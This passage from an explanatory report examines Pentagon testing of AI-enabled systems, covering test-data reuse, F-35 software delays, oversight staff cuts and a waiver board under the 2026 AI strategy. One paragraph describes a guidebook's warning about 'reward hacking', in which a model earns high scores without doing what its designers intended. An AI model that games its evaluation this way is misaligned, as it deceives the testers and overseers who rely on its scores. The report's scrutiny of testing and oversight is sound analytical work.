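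An independent test dataset also loses value each time testers use it, because developers learn something from each score even if they never see the images. If they keep only the changes that raise the score, they gradually fit the model to that dataset, and the model's score rises faster than its performance in the field. Detailed feedback speeds this up. A developer who learns that the model failed on "image 212, a truck under a bridge" can add similar images to the training data and fix that case without fixing the wider weakness.

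Repeated attempts make it more likely that a model will pass by luck, even if each attempt uses fresh data. A model that fails in exactly 1% of trials has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test. If a program submitted 26 such models in a year, each tested on new trials, the chance that at least one would pass is about 73%.

Manual 5000.101 suggests that the independent test dataset should grow over time, which helps, but the old images stay in it. The manual does not limit how often testers may reuse data or require them to retire any. A program could protect its data by reserving some images for major releases, giving developers only a pass or fail result, and replacing part of the set each year.

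### Systems the manual leaves out

Manual 5000.101 focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, or to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The department intends to update the manual when test procedures for these technologies mature. However, the manual already lists "hallucinations", a typical fault of generative AI, among the problems that test plans must cover.

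As of July 2026, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the December 2024 version of the manual with no changes. The only newer testing manual on the list was the February 2026 one on cyber testing. As of June, DAU's change log showed no AI testing document later than the February 2025 guidebook.

In May 2026, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the office that oversees developmental testing, stated that approved AI policy was not yet available and referred testers to the guidebook. According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, instructions and manuals set out what the department requires, while guidebooks explain how to do it.

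That guidebook covers more than the manual. It introduces reinforcement learning and warns testers about "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. It also addresses models that continue to learn during use, and advises testers to repeat both worst-case and average-case tests on them. The Department of Defense left the problems particular to generative AI, and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning, to later editions. One problem with generative models is that people often use them for tasks their developers never trained them to do, so testers have to find out which tasks a model can do reliably as well as how well it does them.

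The Department of Defense (2025) published a separate guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems in September 2025. Autonomy means that a machine carries out a task without outside control. AI is one way to achieve it, but a drone may also be autonomous by following fixed rules, without machine learning. A translation model may use machine learning without acting on its own. Autonomous weapons also come under DoD Directive 3000.09, which requires a senior review before fielding. Among other things, reviewers must confirm that the department can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct problems, and each correction may require new tests.

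A generative AI system that the department acquires still needs operational testing under DoD Instruction 5000.98. Testers can borrow methods from Manual 5000.101, such as withheld data and human-machine trials. But they have to decide for themselves what counts as a correct answer, how many prompts to try and when a new version needs another test.

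## Has continuous testing worked in practice, and has it kept pace with AI?

The F-35 fighter has one of the most detailed public records of frequent military software releases. The aircraft follows the rules for major programs, so its record is not a direct test of the software pathway. But its modernisation plan, Block 4, is also based on delivering new capabilities in small, regular steps.

### The F-35's software releases

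Most F-35s carry an older set of computers and displays, Technology Refresh 2 (TR-2). Newer aircraft carry TR-3, which needs its own software. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the chapter on the aircraft in the Director's annual report for fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), compares the last three versions of the TR-2 software:

| | 30R06 | 30R07 | 30R08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test versions planned | 4 | 3 | 3 |
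| Test versions needed | 7 | 8 | At least 13 |
| First developmental test flight | August 2020 | April 2021 | December 2021 |
| Planned release | April 2021 | May 2022 | March 2023 |
| Actual release | September 2021 | May 2022 | None by September 2025 |
| All planned capabilities? | Yes | No | No |

Only 30R07 came out on time, and it lacked some planned capabilities. For 30R08, developers produced a new test version about every three and a half months for nearly four years without releasing any to the field.

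The Director approved the 30R08 test plan in parts between February 2023 and August 2025, so testers could start on whatever already worked. But in February 2024 the American, British and Australian test team stopped operational testing because of critical faults and unstable software. The team resumed limited testing that October, then spent most of the next year flying unfinished versions to help the developers find faults. Dedicated operational testing began only in September 2025, during a large exercise.

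In fiscal year 2025 the team filed 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, six of them in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E called "an indication of inadequate integration and regression testing". Operational testers found these faults in flight, where each test costs far more than an automated check.

The TR-3 software had worse problems. To make it stable, the program disabled some combat functions that already worked on older aircraft, and the services agreed to accept jets without them. By the end of September 2025, Lockheed Martin had delivered 158 TR-3 aircraft, but none of those that went to the US services was ready for combat. The program office judged the first two TR-3 software versions meant for the field unsuitable for operational testing and now plans to begin that testing with the third.

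F-35 pilots sometimes have to restart the aircraft's mission systems in flight. The maintenance system cannot log these restarts automatically and pilots tend not to report them, so the reliability figures understate the problem. The program does not expect to accredit the simulator's 30R08 model until fiscal year 2027, about five years after the software first flew. The test team carried out only three of nine planned cyber tests in fiscal year 2025, mainly because it had lost staff.

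Software is one reason few F-35s are fully ready. TechRadar's *800 F-35 airplane fleet struggles to justify its $1.6 trillion price tag* reports GAO's finding that 25% of the fleet could perform all its assigned missions in fiscal year 2025, down from 38% in 2021. Air Force officials attributed part of the decline in readiness to software delays in new aircraft, but also cited corrosion.

The F-35 is hard to test by any method because it has two hardware versions and testers need about 12 modified aircraft to be sure of having eight available. Cloud applications don't have these problems.

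### Results across other programs

According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), testing was adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, about the same share as in the previous nine years. Of the systems that the office could judge on each measure, four of 11 (36%) were effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years; three of 13 (23%) were suitable, compared with 48%; and six of 12 (50%) were survivable, compared with 30%. These samples are small. If the true share of effective systems were still 53%, a group of 11 would include four or fewer about one time in five.

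Rapid fielding especially raises the risk of two of the causes of inadequate testing. Some units received systems before any operational test, and some testers examined a version that was not representative of the fielded one. In ten of its 28 evaluation reports, the office could not fully assess performance because early tests and early fielding had produced too little data. It approved 87 test plans that year and rejected one.

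GAO compared the department's written test policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital models of the product and collecting users' views throughout. The policy for the software pathway reflected some of these practices, but the policies for major and middle-tier programs, which account for most weapons spending, largely did not. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

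The Pentagon has also started to collect evidence on the software pathway. The Director's office and the office for developmental testing wrote a survey on how government testers apply DoD Instruction 5000.87. On its *DT&E of Software Guidebook* web page, the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering invites programs to take part but gives no results. The two offices behind the survey promise not to identify programs and mention highlighting lessons "that are positive", so a published summary might reveal little about failures.

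### AI-enabled systems

Public evidence about AI-enabled programs is much thinner. The summary figures in the Director's annual report do not separate them from other systems, and the public record on Maven, the best-known example, covers its use but not its test results. GAO's October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes Maven as a flagship project that detects and identifies objects in images and video. In their commentary *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write that US Central Command used the AI model Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. That figure measures speed, but it does not show how many of the targets were correct or whether testers had examined the software versions that produced them.

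For the October review, GAO surveyed ten defense organisations about one use of AI each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four respondents said that no requirements for their system matched the department's "Responsible AI" principles, which are meant to make AI safe and trustworthy. Three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs. The ten cases are not a representative sample of the 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February 2026. But doubt about monitoring in even three cases is worrying, because a program that does not monitor outputs is unlikely to notice drift.

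The Air Force told GAO that it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind contractors' proprietary models, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an account of GAO's review by the news site Bot Mutiny. Under DoD Manual 5000.101, programs are supposed to secure access to such information in the contract, so the complaint suggests that some have not managed to do so.

Other programs may not learn from these difficulties. In a separate review of AI purchases, defense officials told GAO they were not prepared to share lessons learned, because department policy did not require them to collect any. GAO gave contract terms on testing as an example of what the agencies could have shared.

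### Staff cuts and vacancies

On 27 May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered the Director's office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and predicted savings of more than $300 million a year. It also ended the office's contractor support within seven days.

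The office had 126 authorised civilian positions before the order, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Sources differ on how many were filled. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 106 civilians, while The Washington Times (2025) reported 82, plus 12 military personnel.

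By January 2026 the office had recovered to 45 authorised civilian positions, according to GAO. The cyber assessment program fell from ten positions to five and then returned to nine, but the land warfare group fell from 19 to four and had risen only to five. The reorganisation also abolished the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies.

The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs to oversee, some in unfamiliar fields. When the department stopped work on a support contract, they also had trouble accessing test data for about two months. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre under contract to the department, manages the repository for those data. Evaluators need such records to compare each version of frequently updated software with the last. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the department needs its own repository.

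GAO counted 265 programs on the oversight list in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in fiscal year 2025, a drop similar to the one POGO reported. Some programs were removed because they had finished testing, merged or ended, rather than because of staff cuts. Military Times reports that in February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 active middle-tier efforts, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its oversight of them. Staff feared that the services could use the middle-tier pathway to avoid operational and live fire tests.

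Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the reorganisation "reckless and damaging". Congress asked GAO to review it and ordered the Director's office to report on its effects within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act, but the office had not submitted that report by May 2026. The reorganisation had eliminated the office's senior deputy posts, and the House defense bill for fiscal year 2027 has a section on deputy directors for the office, according to the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor. GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. It did not identify a case in which this had happened, though a smaller office is also less likely to discover one.

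The department's AI office also had vacancies. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI positions were filled in February 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 to August 2025, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's implementation plan were still incomplete in April 2026. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing needs, but officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring.

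### New models within 30 days

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued a strategy to speed up its use of AI. The strategy directs the Chief Digital and AI Office to work with vendors so that the department can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. One of its projects, GenAI.mil, aims to give leading commercial models to three million civilian and military staff, at all classification levels.

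The target conflicts with the deadline for listed programs' test plans, which are usually due 30 days before the test. If a test took place 25 days after a model's release, its plan would be due five days before the release. A reusable plan, supported by a stock of unseen test cases, could solve the paperwork problem.

The testing would still be demanding. The 299 failure-free trials that support a failure rate below 1% come to about ten a day for 30 days. For 20 different tasks, testers would need 5,980 trials, or about 200 a day. A computer can run 200 trials a day if the answers are easy to check, but a unit of soldiers or analysts cannot.

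The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. Under the strategy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with "authority to waive non-statutory requirements". The Under Secretary also makes policy for developmental testing and has overseen the AI office since August 2025. One official is therefore responsible for delivering AI quickly, setting some of its test rules and for the board that can waive them. The Director remains outside this arrangement.

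### What the board can waive

The strategy does not list the requirements that the board may waive. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger*, Amy Henninger, who became Director in March 2026, traced the Director's responsibilities partly to statute and partly to the department's own directives and instructions. The board's power stops at the statutes, which suggests the following division:

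| Testing duty | Source | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Director's approval of operational test plans for major and designated programs | Statute | No |
| Director's report before a major program enters full-rate production | Statute | No |
| Live fire testing of covered systems | Statute | No |
| Operational testing of programs off the oversight list | DoD Instruction 5000.98 | Yes, unless another law requires the test |
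| 30-day deadline for test plans | DoD Instruction 5000.98 | Yes |
| Independent test datasets, data cards and retest triggers | DoD Manual 5000.101 | Yes |

GAO notes that the Director has statutory authority to set operational test policy, so the Director could object if a board under another official waived that policy. The strategy does not address such a conflict.

The statutory duties do little to protect testing requirements for a commercial chatbot. It has no full-rate production decision and nothing to test with live fire, and it would not count as a major program on the software pathway. Unless the Director designated it for oversight, the board could waive most of the testing rules for the chatbot. Even without a waiver, DoD Manual 5000.101 would not apply because it excludes generative AI.

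A program that receives a waiver can still test voluntarily. But the strategy does not require the board to publish or explain its waivers, so outsiders may not learn which tests a program skipped.

Congress can write AI testing into law, which the board has no power to change. According to INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, the House and Senate versions of the fiscal year 2026 defense authorization act both called for teams from across the department to oversee and assess AI models.

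### The dispute over speed

The Department of War argues that it is in a race and that models improve too quickly for it to rely on ones that are months or years old. It writes in its strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but offers no data to support that comparison. It orders measures of deployment speed, usage and mission impact, and benchmarks for "model objectivity", but names no measure of reliability or of failures in use in the unclassified text.

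Better evidence for speed comes from GAO, which found in 2025 that major programs were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from ten in 2019. Waiting also puts troops at risk, because they have to fight with older equipment. Hegseth made this argument in a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument is strongest when the old system is clearly worse and the new one is easy to withdraw, and weaker for a targeting tool, whose errors may kill people before anyone notices them.

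The Director's office also favours faster testing. Henninger promised senators a push for speed and automation (*Henninger opening statement*). The office's annual report proposes building diagnostics into software and using data from contractors' tests and early use. Those changes would reduce duplicated work, but evaluators would still have to judge whether the data were good enough.

Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers needed to be removed, but they criticize the department for not building the staff and facilities to evaluate what it now adopts. In May 2026, for example, it increased the number of AI companies approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation capacity. They think rushed evaluation could also slow adoption, because operators will avoid a model whose weaknesses are unknown.

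They cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Its age makes it poor evidence about the reliability of current models, but the wide range supports their point that testers must examine each model and task separately. GAO's findings on vacancies and lost expertise support their case more directly.

In June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which called for deploying new models within about a month. According to Kane and Chaudhry, one of the memorandum's four pillars was assurance, meaning that AI should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and follow the law. But they write that the memorandum did not name an office to do the assurance work or direct any money to it.

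They also report that the department missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and had not explained their status by mid-August, but do not show that weak evaluation caused the delay. The delay suggests that the power to waive rules was not enough to keep the projects on schedule.
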